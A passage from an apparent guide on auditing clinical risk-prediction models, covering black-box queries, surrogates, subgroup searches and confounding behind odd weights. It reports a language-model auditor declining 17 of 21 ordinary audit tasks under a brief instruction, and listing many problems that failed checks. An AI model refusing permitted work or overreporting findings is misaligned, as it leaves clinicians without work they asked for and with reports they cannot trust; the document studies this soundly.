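Rounding makes small effects hard to measure. On a screen that shows whole percentages, adding chronic lung disease to the example patient changes the risk from 8% to 6%, so the weight could be anywhere from −0.15 to −0.47. Starting near 50% is better because a percentage point there corresponds to the smallest change in log-odds. A 70-year-old who breathes 30 times a minute, with a lactate of 4.0 and a creatinine of 2.0, has a risk of exactly 50%. Adding lung disease changes the display to 41%, which narrows the weight to between −0.32 and −0.40.

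Some products show only whether an alert fires. The analyst can then find the lactate level that triggers the alert by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Seven queries will locate this threshold to within 0.1 mmol/L in a range of 10 mmol/L. In the ward score, lung disease raises the lactate threshold by 0.38/0.50, or 0.76 mmol/L, so the analyst can tell from the alerts alone that lung disease lowers the score.

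Invented patients, like the points on a partial dependence curve, can combine values that could not occur together. A few rules help to avoid this:

- Start from a real patient's record, with the identifying details removed, instead of a set of averages.
- Keep each value within the range found among real patients whose other inputs are similar.
- Keep related inputs consistent. If the model uses both the latest respiratory rate and the highest of the past 24 hours, raising the first to 30 means raising the second to at least 30.
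- Respect the coding. A patient cannot have a stroke visible on a CT scan if nobody did a scan.
- Change inputs together when an illness would change them together, as shock lowers blood pressure and raises lactate.

### Constructed critical patients

An ordinary test set contains few patients in extreme danger, so a model can do well on it and still predict poorly for those patients. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues built 177,507 artificial patients to test models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. Most were based on five real patients who had survived and whose vital signs were healthy. The team changed one vital sign, or several at once, to dangerous values within the range found in the data, and checked whether the predicted risk rose above the alert threshold.

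| Share of dangerous cases recognised | Logistic regression | Neural network | Neural network that first processes each vital sign separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign changed | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several changed | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |

Overall, the models missed 66% of the injuries in the constructed cases. Two kinds of boosted-tree model barely responded to changes in vital signs, although they had done well on the ordinary test set. The team found similar gaps in cancer models. One breast cancer survival model never raised an alert when only tumour size changed, however large the tumour became.

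These percentages depend on how the team labelled the cases. The team counted every patient whose vital signs stayed in a dangerous range as a death, but a real patient with one abnormal measurement and otherwise healthy ones may well survive. Doctors reviewed only 18 cases, and the team labelled the rest from published ranges. The cases with several changes were also much further from the training data than the ordinary test patients (33.4 against 12.4 on a measure of distance between datasets). Twelve of the reviewed cases showed a patient getting steadily worse. The three models in the table recognised 44% of these on average, but the team had built these cases by searching for changes that would mislead one of the networks.

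Comparisons between two constructed patients are more convincing because they need no label. One network predicted a risk of 0.58 for a patient who scored 3 out of 6 for movement on the Glasgow Coma Scale, and 0.01 for an otherwise identical patient who scored 1. When Pias and colleagues raised six vital signs to dangerous levels together, the logistic regression lowered its predicted risk every time. It had negative coefficients for 13 of its 17 measurements, including temperature. It also could not have raised the risk for both very slow and very fast breathing with a single coefficient.

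A hospital can therefore write its own tests as pairs of patients, each with a rule such as "the second patient must not score lower than the first", and ask its clinicians to approve each test before anyone runs it.

### Fitting a surrogate and judging its fit

One-at-a-time queries become unmanageable when a model has many inputs. An alternative is to score several thousand realistic patients and fit a surrogate, a simpler model that reproduces those scores. The surrogate's target is the vendor's prediction, so the analyst needs no outcomes. If f is the vendor's log-odds for a patient, g is the surrogate's, and f̄ is the average of f, the usual measure of fit is

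R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

An R² of 1 means the surrogate's predictions match the model's exactly. The analyst should calculate R² on patients whose data were not used to fit the surrogate and who resemble those the hospital treats.

A surrogate with a high R² can still miss something important. Suppose the model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the model wrongly subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds for 6% of patients. A surrogate that matches the model's average and reproduces everything except this subtraction has an error variance of 0.06 × 0.94 × 1.0², or 0.056. Dividing by 1.5² gives 0.025, so R² is still 0.975, even though the surrogate doesn't reveal that the model underestimates risk for those patients.

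The average size of the error in log-odds is easier to interpret. For example, an average error of 0.126 is about the difference between risks of 20% and 22%. The analyst should also list the patients for whom the surrogate and the model disagree most. If those patients have something in common, the surrogate is missing part of how the model scores them.

### Subgroups, reversed directions and steps

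That list leads to a more systematic search. To find a subgroup whose score departs from what its other inputs imply, the analyst writes the model's log-odds as

f(x) ≈ a(x) + δ × (1 if the patient is in the subgroup, otherwise 0)

where a(x) is an additive model. Fitting both parts together gives δ, the subgroup's departure. With 20 yes-or-no conditions there are 1,350 subgroups defined by one, two or three of them, which a computer can try quickly.

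In the ward score, patients with chronic lung disease have a δ of zero because the lung disease term already accounts for their lower scores. The oddity in Puzzle B would appear instead in a search for reversed directions. This search uses partial dependence curves to look for known risk factors that lower the average score. The same curves also show abrupt steps, such as a jump in the score at a particular age or blood pressure.

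Using a curve for creatinine in a(x) avoids a false alarm. With a straight line, patients with values far above 10 would seem to score too low, when the only cause is the limit in the formula.

Since the model normally returns the same output for the same input, a departure among the scored patients comes from the model, not from chance variation in their outcomes. It may still be too small to matter, so the analyst should set a minimum size before searching. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) wrote a script that searched for all three kinds of problem and reported subgroups and steps of at least 0.5 on the log-odds scale. They compared it with a language model that had to devise its own search.

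### A blinded test with planted flaws

Liu and Yang used the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. They trained eight models on the 11,749 patients who enrolled up to March 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who enrolled later. The models used 25 facts recorded at enrolment, such as age, consciousness and blood pressure. Half the models predicted death within six months, and the other half predicted death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an additive model with some interactions, a boosted-tree model and a neural network. They left these eight models unaltered and made three flawed copies of each.

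| Planted flaw | What the researchers changed | Language model: runs that found it | Script: models in which it found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup scored too low | Subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds of 6–13% of patients | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed direction | Reversed the effect of an established risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | Added or subtracted 1.0 above a random cut in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

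The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model made by OpenAI. It wrote code that ran in a separate tool, which returned only the audited model's predictions. The auditor received no patient records and made up its own inputs. Its instructions were the same for clean and flawed copies of a model. They listed the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules beforehand, ran three audits of each of the 32 models, and had a program judge the replies. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

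GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. It missed the smallest reversal, which involved a disorder of spatial perception with an average effect of 0.29 in the clean model. The other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

The script found all 24 flaws. The people who wrote it knew which three kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, while the language model had to rely on its own medical knowledge. But a hospital can write a script like this too, and most of the work is deciding what would count as a problem.

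GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate in each run. Its surrogates had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an additive surrogate the researchers fitted. The neural networks were the hardest to reproduce. The language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the researchers' version, so they are more useful for calculation than for reading.

### Most reported problems failed the check

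The flaw was usually first on the list, but the lists were long. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them by querying the audited model again. A reported step or subgroup passed if it was in the stated direction and changed the log-odds by at least 0.25, roughly the difference between a 10% and a 12.5% risk. A reported reversal passed if the risk factor lowered the average score. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. They sorted the failures after seeing this result.

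| Reported problem | Checked | Passed | Real but too small | True of some patients only | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversed direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were small but real steps in the models. A boosted-tree model is built from steps, so an auditor that reports every step will produce a long list even when nothing is wrong. The auditor reported about 19 problems per run for the boosted trees and 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

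Reports of a reversed direction deserve more suspicion. Only 22 passed, and 21 of those came from runs that had found a planted reversal, so at most one of the other 92 reports was right about the model's average behaviour. Such a report might easily impress someone investigating Puzzle B, because it sounds like a medical finding.

Runs on clean models listed an average of 17.3 problems, compared with 10.0 for flawed models. Of the 24 runs on clean models, 21 listed at least one problem. The first item passed the check in only six of those runs, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model. A long list or an alarming first item is therefore not evidence that a model has a serious fault.

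This matters more in practice than in the study, where three-quarters of the models had a planted flaw. Suppose one purchased model in ten has a flaw of this kind and audits perform as they did in the study. Among 100 models, the audits would list the serious flaw first for about nine, but they would also list something for about 79 of the 90 sound models. Only about one first item in nine would be the serious flaw.

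The check requires few resources and no outcome data. The hospital can have a program query the model about each reported problem, discard those below a size set in advance, and pass the rest to clinicians.

The researchers planted only three kinds of flaw, and the flaws were large. A shift of 1.0 in log-odds turns a risk of 10% into 23% or 4%. The instructions also named these kinds of flaw, so the result does not show how well the language model would do with one that nobody had thought to mention. It would be most useful for such flaws, since a script can already search for known kinds. The study used one language model and one well-known public dataset.

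Liu and Yang also asked for unexpected medical relationships, and the results were weaker. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 in the clean models. Only 68 of them (11%) held in the patients enrolled later, meaning that the effect was in the stated direction and statistically significant after adjustment for all the inputs. Random pairs of inputs held 6% of the time. A standard statistical scan of the training data produced 101 candidates, of which 28% held.

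When the researchers kept only the relationships that were also significant in the training data, the two methods were about equal, at 33% and 30%. The scan had also found 16 of the 19 distinct relationships from the language model that passed both tests. A relationship can be present in a model and still not hold in later patients, for instance because the model learned noise in its training data, so auditing a model by querying it cannot establish a medical discovery.

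### Whether access to the weights helps

The evidence so far suggests that an audit is possible even if a vendor refuses to hand over its model file. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, so they knew every true relationship in the data. Some networks contained a planted threshold or interaction. One was trained on records missing many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took these women home to die.

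When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It found the group with missing deaths in all six runs, three with access to the weights and three with predictions alone. On the matching network without the bias, it raised one false alarm, in a run with access to the weights. Without a tool for calculation, it became unreliable on networks of 3,457 weights, even though it could see all of them.

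The wording of the request also mattered. Without calculations and with only a one-sentence general instruction, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because nobody had specified what a subgroup's other characteristics "imply". It declined none when a longer instruction told it to choose a sensible reference and state it. A script that tried every combination of conditions found the group with missing deaths in under a second, although it put the age boundary at 70. The networks were small and the data simulated, but the study of real stroke patients gave a similar result for its two clean neural networks, where access to the weights raised the surrogates' R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

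*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested the opposite of query-only access, giving a language model the weights but no way to run calculations. The small networks applied four written rules to decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but cleared only two of five healthy ones when it was not forced to answer.

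Without access to the weights and with at most 150 test requests per network, the same language model found all five of the hidden rules and shifted thresholds it was given, in two to three minutes each. Each method found a hidden trigger in only one of the three networks that had one. The trigger sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Such a narrow fault is easy to miss. If volumes run evenly from 80 to 400 and one request in five has a missing structure, 150 random requests have only about a 31% chance of including one that sets off the trigger.

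Nusrat and Nusrat's quickest method needed no language model. They wrote the four rules as code and compared its decisions with each network's on about 400,000 requests. This took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks and separated every flawed one from every healthy one. Most risk scores aren't fully specified by rules like these, but parts of their behaviour are, such as input limits, defaults for missing values and alert thresholds. A hospital should test those parts exhaustively.

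### What a buyer can ask for

Hospitals in the United States will soon be able to demand less documentation about predictive tools. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified record software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover the tool's developer and funder, intended use and patients, known risks and limits, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance and monitoring plans.

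A new federal rule, HTI-5, removes this requirement, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The government published it on 28 October 2026, and Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. Until then, a hospital can still rely on the old rule, so it would be sensible to request and save the source attributes for every tool it uses.

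The American Hospital Association had asked the government to keep the requirement, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. Vendors may go on supplying the information voluntarily, and they may have other duties. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their contracts with customers, the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration where these apply, and the laws against discrimination. For most of what an investigator needs, though, the contract will now be the main lever. It should secure:

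- the information that the source attributes covered, including the exact definition of the label;
- a specification of every input, with its unit, accepted range, limits and default for missing values;
- a test connection that accepts invented patients and returns an unrounded probability;
- permission to send many thousands of queries and to share the results with an outside analyst;
- a version number with every score, and notice before any change to the model.

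The hospital should save its test patients and their scores, and resubmit the same patients after every update. If the scores change and the vendor has not announced a new version, the hospital can show the vendor both sets of scores as evidence.

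## Patterns that come from care, selection and chance

Once a replay has ruled out a software bug and a direct test has confirmed the input's effect, the investigator has to find out why the model learned that pattern from its training data.

A weight can have an unexpected sign, or be too large or too small, because of chance, misclassification, selection, confounding, treatment, or an effect that differs between groups of patients. Labels that record the wrong outcome and shortcuts, such as relying on which scanner was used, can also produce odd weights, but they need other tests.

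Many of the results below are odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of the outcome among patients with a finding, divided by the odds among patients without it. It equals e raised to the power of the coefficient, so an odds ratio below 1 means the coefficient is negative. The ward score's coefficient of −0.38 for chronic lung disease corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.68.

### Chance

A small training set can give an input the wrong sign by chance. Researchers studied metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in a newborn's blood that can follow a lack of oxygen. The risk rose with the length of the pregnancy, as doctors would expect (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.27). But many of the random samples they drew from the same data gave an odds ratio below 1, which would mean that the risk fell as pregnancies got longer.

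| Patients in each sample | Samples with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37.3% |
| 100 | 33.5% |
| 250 | 25.4% |
| 500 | 18.3% |
| 1,000 | 11.0% |

If the true coefficient is a positive number β with standard error SE, the chance of a wrong sign is roughly Φ(−β/SE), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. An 11.0% chance of a wrong sign at 1,000 patients corresponds to a true coefficient 1.23 standard errors above zero. With 4,000 patients, the same coefficient would be about 2.45 standard errors above zero, and fewer than 1% of samples would give the wrong sign.

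For a yes-or-no input considered alone, the standard error of the coefficient is

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of patients with each combination of input and outcome. The smallest of the four matters most. If only ten patients with a rare diagnosis died, the standard error is at least 0.32, even in a database of a million admissions.

Refitting the model on random resamples of the training patients, or better, on patients from a later year, tests whether the sign of an input's weight is due to chance. If the sign often changes, it needs no medical explanation. A model with many weak inputs is likely to have some wrong signs. With 40 such inputs, each with an 11% chance of the wrong sign, four or five would be wrong on average.

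### Misclassification

Sometimes the records are wrong about an input, or the developers have split its values at an unhelpful threshold. In the same research on newborns, fever during labour had an odds ratio of 0.86, as if it protected the baby. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a mother with a raised temperature uses more oxygen. When they moved the threshold for fever from 37.8°C to 38.5°C, the odds ratio rose to 1.43. Developers who have the actual measurements can fit a curve to them instead of choosing a threshold.

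Random errors in a yes-or-no input usually weaken its effect instead of reversing it. Suppose that a proportion P of the patients recorded as having a disease really have it, a proportion N of those recorded as free of it really are, and the errors have nothing to do with the outcome. In a simple comparison of the two groups,

recorded difference in risk = (P + N − 1) × true difference in risk

With P at 90% and N at 95%, the recorded difference is 85% of the true one. The sign reverses only if P and N add up to less than 1, which would mean the records were worse than chance. An investigator who suspects misclassification behind a reversed sign should therefore look for a swapped code, or for errors more common among patients who had the outcome.

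Even a few errors of that second kind can seriously distort results. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared a simple extraction of pneumonia records with a reliable reference version from an earlier study. Errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the death rate. Manual review found mistakes both in which patients the extraction included and in how it described them. Narrowing the definition of the patient group improved the result, but the researchers warn that a much narrower group might have its own biases, which would be hard to estimate.

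When two inputs measure almost the same thing, as weight and body mass index do, one may get a coefficient with the wrong sign. Merging them into one input and refitting the model shows whether their combined effect is sensible.

### Selection

Selection distorts a weight when the input and the outcome both affect who gets into the data. In a study of patients with suspected clots in the deep veins of the leg, men's odds of having a clot were 1.84 times women's, although such clots are less common in men in the general population. A possible reason for the reversal is that family doctors suspect clots more readily in women, and so refer more women who turn out not to have one.

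To test this, the researchers assumed that women without a clot were twice as likely to enter the study as they should have been, and gave each of them half the weight. The odds ratio for men fell to 0.92, with an interval of 0.62 to 1.36. But this result follows almost directly from the assumption. Halving the number of women without a clot doubles the women's odds of having one, which halves the odds ratio for men. Assuming these women were overrepresented by any factor above 1.84 would have brought the odds ratio below 1. The calculation is still useful because the investigator can use it to work out how strong the selection would have to be. To find out whether it was that strong, the investigator could check the referral records, which might show how often doctors refer men and women with the same symptoms.

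Developers can introduce selection themselves by keeping only patients with plenty of data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care in *Hidden in plain sight*. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical health, where higher classes mean sicker patients, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A model trained only on patients with complete records will therefore learn from a sicker group than the one it scores.

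Published research can be selective too, and then the expectation may be wrong. A pooled analysis of throat cancer studies suggested that patients with a mutation in p53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours, were less likely to relapse or die, with a hazard ratio (a comparison of rates over time) of 0.45. Only three of the six studies had reported this outcome, apparently because they had found an effect. A second analysis used overall survival figures from all six studies to compensate for the missing results. Its hazard ratio was 0.76, with an interval of 0.40 to 1.42, which is no clear evidence of an effect.

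### Confounding

In a model of low haemoglobin in blood donors, people who had given blood more often in the past two years had lower odds of a low reading (odds ratio 0.92), even though giving blood removes haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. People with plenty of haemoglobin can keep donating, while others have to stop, a pattern known as the healthy donor effect. When the researchers added each donor's previous haemoglobin reading to the model, the odds ratio became 1.00.

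In linear regression, the effect of leaving out a variable has an exact formula:

observed weight = own weight + (weight of the omitted variable × its average change per unit of the input)

The second and third quantities apply when both variables are in the model. For blood donors, a high earlier reading lowers the risk, and frequent donors have higher readings, so the product is negative. If it is larger in magnitude than the input's own positive weight, the sign reverses. The formula is only approximate for logistic regression, but it shows that to reverse the sign, a confounder must be related to both the input and the outcome strongly enough for the product to outweigh the input's own effect.

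An investigator can test for this by adding the suspected variable and refitting the model. They should check the new value as well as whether the odd sign has gone. In the blood donor result, the odds ratio of 1.00 means that the apparent benefit of frequent donation disappeared, but the expected harm did not appear. Earlier donations may already have lowered the earlier haemoglobin reading, in which case adding that reading would also remove part of the harm from the estimate.

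### Treatment

A warning sign often prompts staff to treat the patient. If the treatment works, fewer patients with the sign have the outcome, so the model learns a lower risk for them. This is a treatment effect on the label. In the research on newborns, the treatment may have been caesarean delivery. Adding caesarean delivery to the model changed the odds ratio for fever from 0.86 to 1.08.

A treatment has to be very effective, and common, to reverse a sign instead of merely weakening it. Suppose a disease multiplies the risk by m and the treatment multiplies it by k. Staff treat a share p₁ of patients with the disease and a share p₀ of everybody else. The recorded risk is lower in patients with the disease only if

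m × [1 − p₁ × (1 − k)] < 1 − p₀ × (1 − k)

If staff treat everyone with the disease and nobody else, this becomes m × k < 1. A treatment that halves a doubled risk only brings it back to normal. An investigator can use the formula to reject the explanation early if the hospital's treatment rates are too low for it.

Adding the treatment to the model can help explain an unexpected weight, but the live model usually can't include it because the score has to appear before staff decide on treatment. The test also fails when every patient with the warning sign gets the treatment, because the data then cannot separate the effects of the two. Doctors may also give a treatment mainly to their sickest patients, which makes it look less effective than it is, or even harmful.

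### Effects that differ between groups

An input can raise the risk in some patients and lower it in others. Fever had an odds ratio of 0.47 among women who had epidural pain relief during labour and 3.16 among those who did not. A model with a single coefficient for fever averages the two effects, so the coefficient depends on how many women in the training data had an epidural. Adding an interaction term tests for this by letting the effect of fever differ between the groups.

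True effects in opposite directions are rare in medicine, so a result like this calls for further questions about the two groups.

### Several explanations for one finding

By this point the fever result has three successful adjustments, and each suggests a different cause.

| Model | Odds ratio for fever | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 37.8°C | 0.86 | 0.68–1.08 |
| Threshold 38.5°C | 1.43 | 0.99–2.08 |
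| Caesarean delivery added | 1.08 | 0.86–1.34 |
| Women with an epidural | 0.47 | 0.35–0.64 |
| Women without an epidural | 3.16 | 2.16–4.64 |

Chance is a fourth possibility. The original interval includes 1, so there may have been no protective effect to explain. Changing the threshold and adding caesarean delivery both moved the odds ratio above 1, but the new intervals also include 1. The difference between the epidural groups is by far the clearest result in the table, but it does not rule out the other causes, and several may act together.

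An adjustment that restores the expected sign does not prove that the investigator has found the cause, because anyone who tries enough adjustments will probably find one that works. It is better to list the candidate causes beforehand, test them all, and report the ones that failed. The most useful tests are those whose results would differ depending on which cause is right. If caesareans explain the fever result, women with a fever must have had more caesareans than women without one. If the threshold explains it, a curve of risk against temperature should be flat or falling near 37.8°C and rise only at higher temperatures.

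### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of treatment affecting the label comes from an American research project of the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a program that produced readable rules had learned from one of the project's datasets that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

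According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors on the project about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Staff then treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients because, although it could have dealt with asthma, it could not see what else the networks had learned.

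Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to data from the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They had records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Each record had 46 inputs covering medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained an additive model with some interactions on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. It had a 0.857 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and its curves were easy to read.

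The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these two patterns as well, but said that both needed further investigation. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) later reported that, in the same dataset, the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. The results did not depend on the type of model.

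The explanation for the asthma rule is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of experienced doctors, and nobody had tested it the way the researchers on newborns tested caesarean delivery. The dataset's 46 inputs did not include the treatment patients received, so the model could not adjust for it. Neither account of the rule gives the share of asthma patients who went to intensive care or their death rate without it.

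It also combines two causes with different consequences. If people with asthma arrive earlier in the illness, they are less sick on arrival, and a hospital could rely on the lower risk as long as they keep coming early. If their risk is lower because of intensive care, it will rise as soon as the hospital uses the model to send them home. To separate the two causes, an investigator would need to know how long each patient had been ill on arrival and what treatment followed.

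### Why a test on held-out patients misses this

Developers usually test a model on patients whose records they have kept out of training. In the pneumonia project, those patients came from the same dataset as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. Few of the test patients with asthma died, so a model that predicted a low risk for them was right.

A model that gave the risk without treatment would have scored worse in testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8% of asthma patients die with the usual intensive care and 20% would die without it. On held-out patients, a prediction of 8% matches the death rate. A prediction of 20% raises the average squared error by (0.20 − 0.08)², or 0.0144, even though a doctor needs the 20% figure to decide whether a patient can safely go home. A model can therefore score better on such a test because it has learned the effects of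 treatment more thoroughly.

Testing at a second hospital does not help if its staff treat asthma the same way. It is more informative to group the held-out patients by treatment and compare predicted with observed deaths in each group. If the predictions are about right for asthma patients in intensive care but far too low for those on ordinary wards, treatment is a likely cause of the pattern. The comparison has to allow for how ill the patients were, because doctors do not choose patients for intensive care at random.

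### Missing values as signals

The pneumonia data also show that a missing measurement can carry information. A value of 0 meant that staff had not measured something or had assumed it was normal. Most patients had a urea of 0, and the model predicted a lower risk for them. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy.

Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and there were no values between 40 and 120, apparently because every rate in that range had become 0. The model's curve was flat across that range, where it had no data. If a hospital connected such a model to live monitors, most patients would have real heart rates, such as 70 or 80, that were absent from the training data, and a replay test would not catch the problem.

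Coding a missing value as normal can also make a weight too large. In a hypothetical group of patients, 80% have no lactate test, and 2% of them deteriorate. Another 10% have a lactate of 1 mmol/L and a 6% risk, and the last 10% have a lactate of 3 mmol/L and a 12% risk. Among tested patients, the log-odds of deterioration rise by 0.76 between 1 and 3 mmol/L, which gives a weight of 0.38 per mmol/L. If the developers enter 1 for everyone without a test, the average risk at 1 falls to 2.4%. The weight then more than doubles to 0.85 because it partly reflects the doctors' decision to order the test.

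To check for this, the analyst adds a yes-or-no input for whether the patient had the test and refits the model. In the example, the lactate weight returns to 0.38 and the new input gets a weight of 1.14. eCARTv5's 24-hour limit on old lactate results addresses a related problem.

### What the timing of a test shows

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how well orders for 272 common laboratory tests predicted survival about three years later. After allowing for age, sex and race, merely having had the test was associated with whether the patient survived for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive. These 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors often order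 at routine check-ups.

They then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test of the same kind). The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing predicted better than the result for 118 of these (68%). The difference was large for white cell counts.

| When staff ordered the white cell count | Result | Patients who survived |
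|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last one | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last one | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last one | High | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal blood test result at four in the morning had worse survival than those with an abnormal one in the afternoon, because doctors rarely order blood tests at night unless they are worried. Whether patients were staying in hospital explained only part of the difference between hours.

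In Agniel and colleagues' tables, the timing of a creatinine test predicted survival better than its result did, but for lactate the result was the better predictor. Both tests are inputs to the ward score. The comparisons use data from 2001 to 2006 and deliberately simple models. Each model includes only one kind of test plus age, sex and race, so a fuller model could rank timing and result differently. The results of some blood tests also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test may carry some biological information.

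A model can pick up these effects without the time of a test as an input, through the number of results in the past day, the time since the last one, or a default for a missing result. If one of these inputs has a surprisingly large weight, the investigator should ask what makes staff order the test. The weight may be useful, since it captures a doctor's unrecorded worry, but it depends on local habits. If a hospital begins to test every patient at 4 am, an early-morning result will no longer indicate concern, but the model will still score it as if it did. Agniel and colleagues accept that a survival model built on such information might work only at the two hospitals they studied.

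An alert score that rises because a doctor has ordered an urgent test may be accurate but give that doctor no new information. An analyst can measure the order's effect on the score by scoring the same patients with and without the information that staff ordered the test, keeping all other inputs the same.

### Jumps and dips at treatment thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises smoothly with a blood test result and reaches 10% at the level where treatment begins. If the treatment halves the risk and every doctor follows the rule, the recorded risk drops from 10% to 5% at that level and then climbs again. If doctors follow the rule loosely, the drop becomes a gradual dip. A flexible enough model will learn either shape.

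Lengerich and colleagues looked for such shapes in the pneumonia data and in three sets of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, covering about three decades. They used additive models built from small trees, which can reproduce sudden jumps that smoother curves miss. To test for a jump, they replaced the curve around the threshold with a straight line and measured how much worse the line fitted the outcomes. To find dips, they searched for places where a rising curve began to fall. They ignored curves that fell and then rose, because these usually mark the healthy range in the middle. They also refitted the model on resampled patients to see which shapes might be noise.

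Blood sodium gave one of the clearest results. The healthy range is 135 to 145 mEq/L, and the risk of death rises above it, as expected. But in all three sets of records, the risk began to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the most recent set, doctors also gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards. A model trained on these records would score a patient with very high sodium as safer than one with moderately high sodium, and could direct treatment away from the patients who need it most.

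Creatinine showed a similar reversal. In the most recent records, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis, a slow form of blood filtering for very sick patients, rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Other patterns faded as care changed. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the decades, although one at 80 remained.

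The match between the curves and the recorded treatments supports the explanation but does not prove it. For example, many patients with very high creatinine may have had kidney failure for years and be stable on regular dialysis, unlike patients whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues say that proof would need prospective studies, and that sparse data can also produce apparent jumps.

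The position of a jump in a risk curve is a clue to its cause. A jump at a treatment guideline's threshold suggests an effect of care, and the next step is to plot how often patients on either side of it received the treatment. A jump at an arbitrary value is more likely to be noise. Some cases remain unclear, such as the jumps at ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model's risk curve. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They thought the jump at 86 might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but also that it might not be real, because the estimates there were less certain.

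### Solving Puzzle B

The review of 200 training rows showed that misclassification is unlikely to explain the negative weight on chronic lung disease. The investigator next asks the vendor for the numbers behind the coefficient of −0.38. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that patients with and without lung disease are alike on the other four inputs.

The vendor trained on 20,000 patients. Of the 3,000 with lung disease, 195 deteriorated (6.5%), compared with 1,573 of the other 17,000 (9.25%). The coefficient for lung disease has a standard error of 0.079 and is almost five standard errors below zero, so chance is not a reasonable explanation. Selection would explain it if the sickest lung patients had gone straight to intensive care and never reached the wards, but according to the admission records, patients with and without lung disease went straight there about equally often. Adjusting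 for smoking and other recorded illnesses hardly changes the coefficient, and it is negative in both sexes and at all ages.

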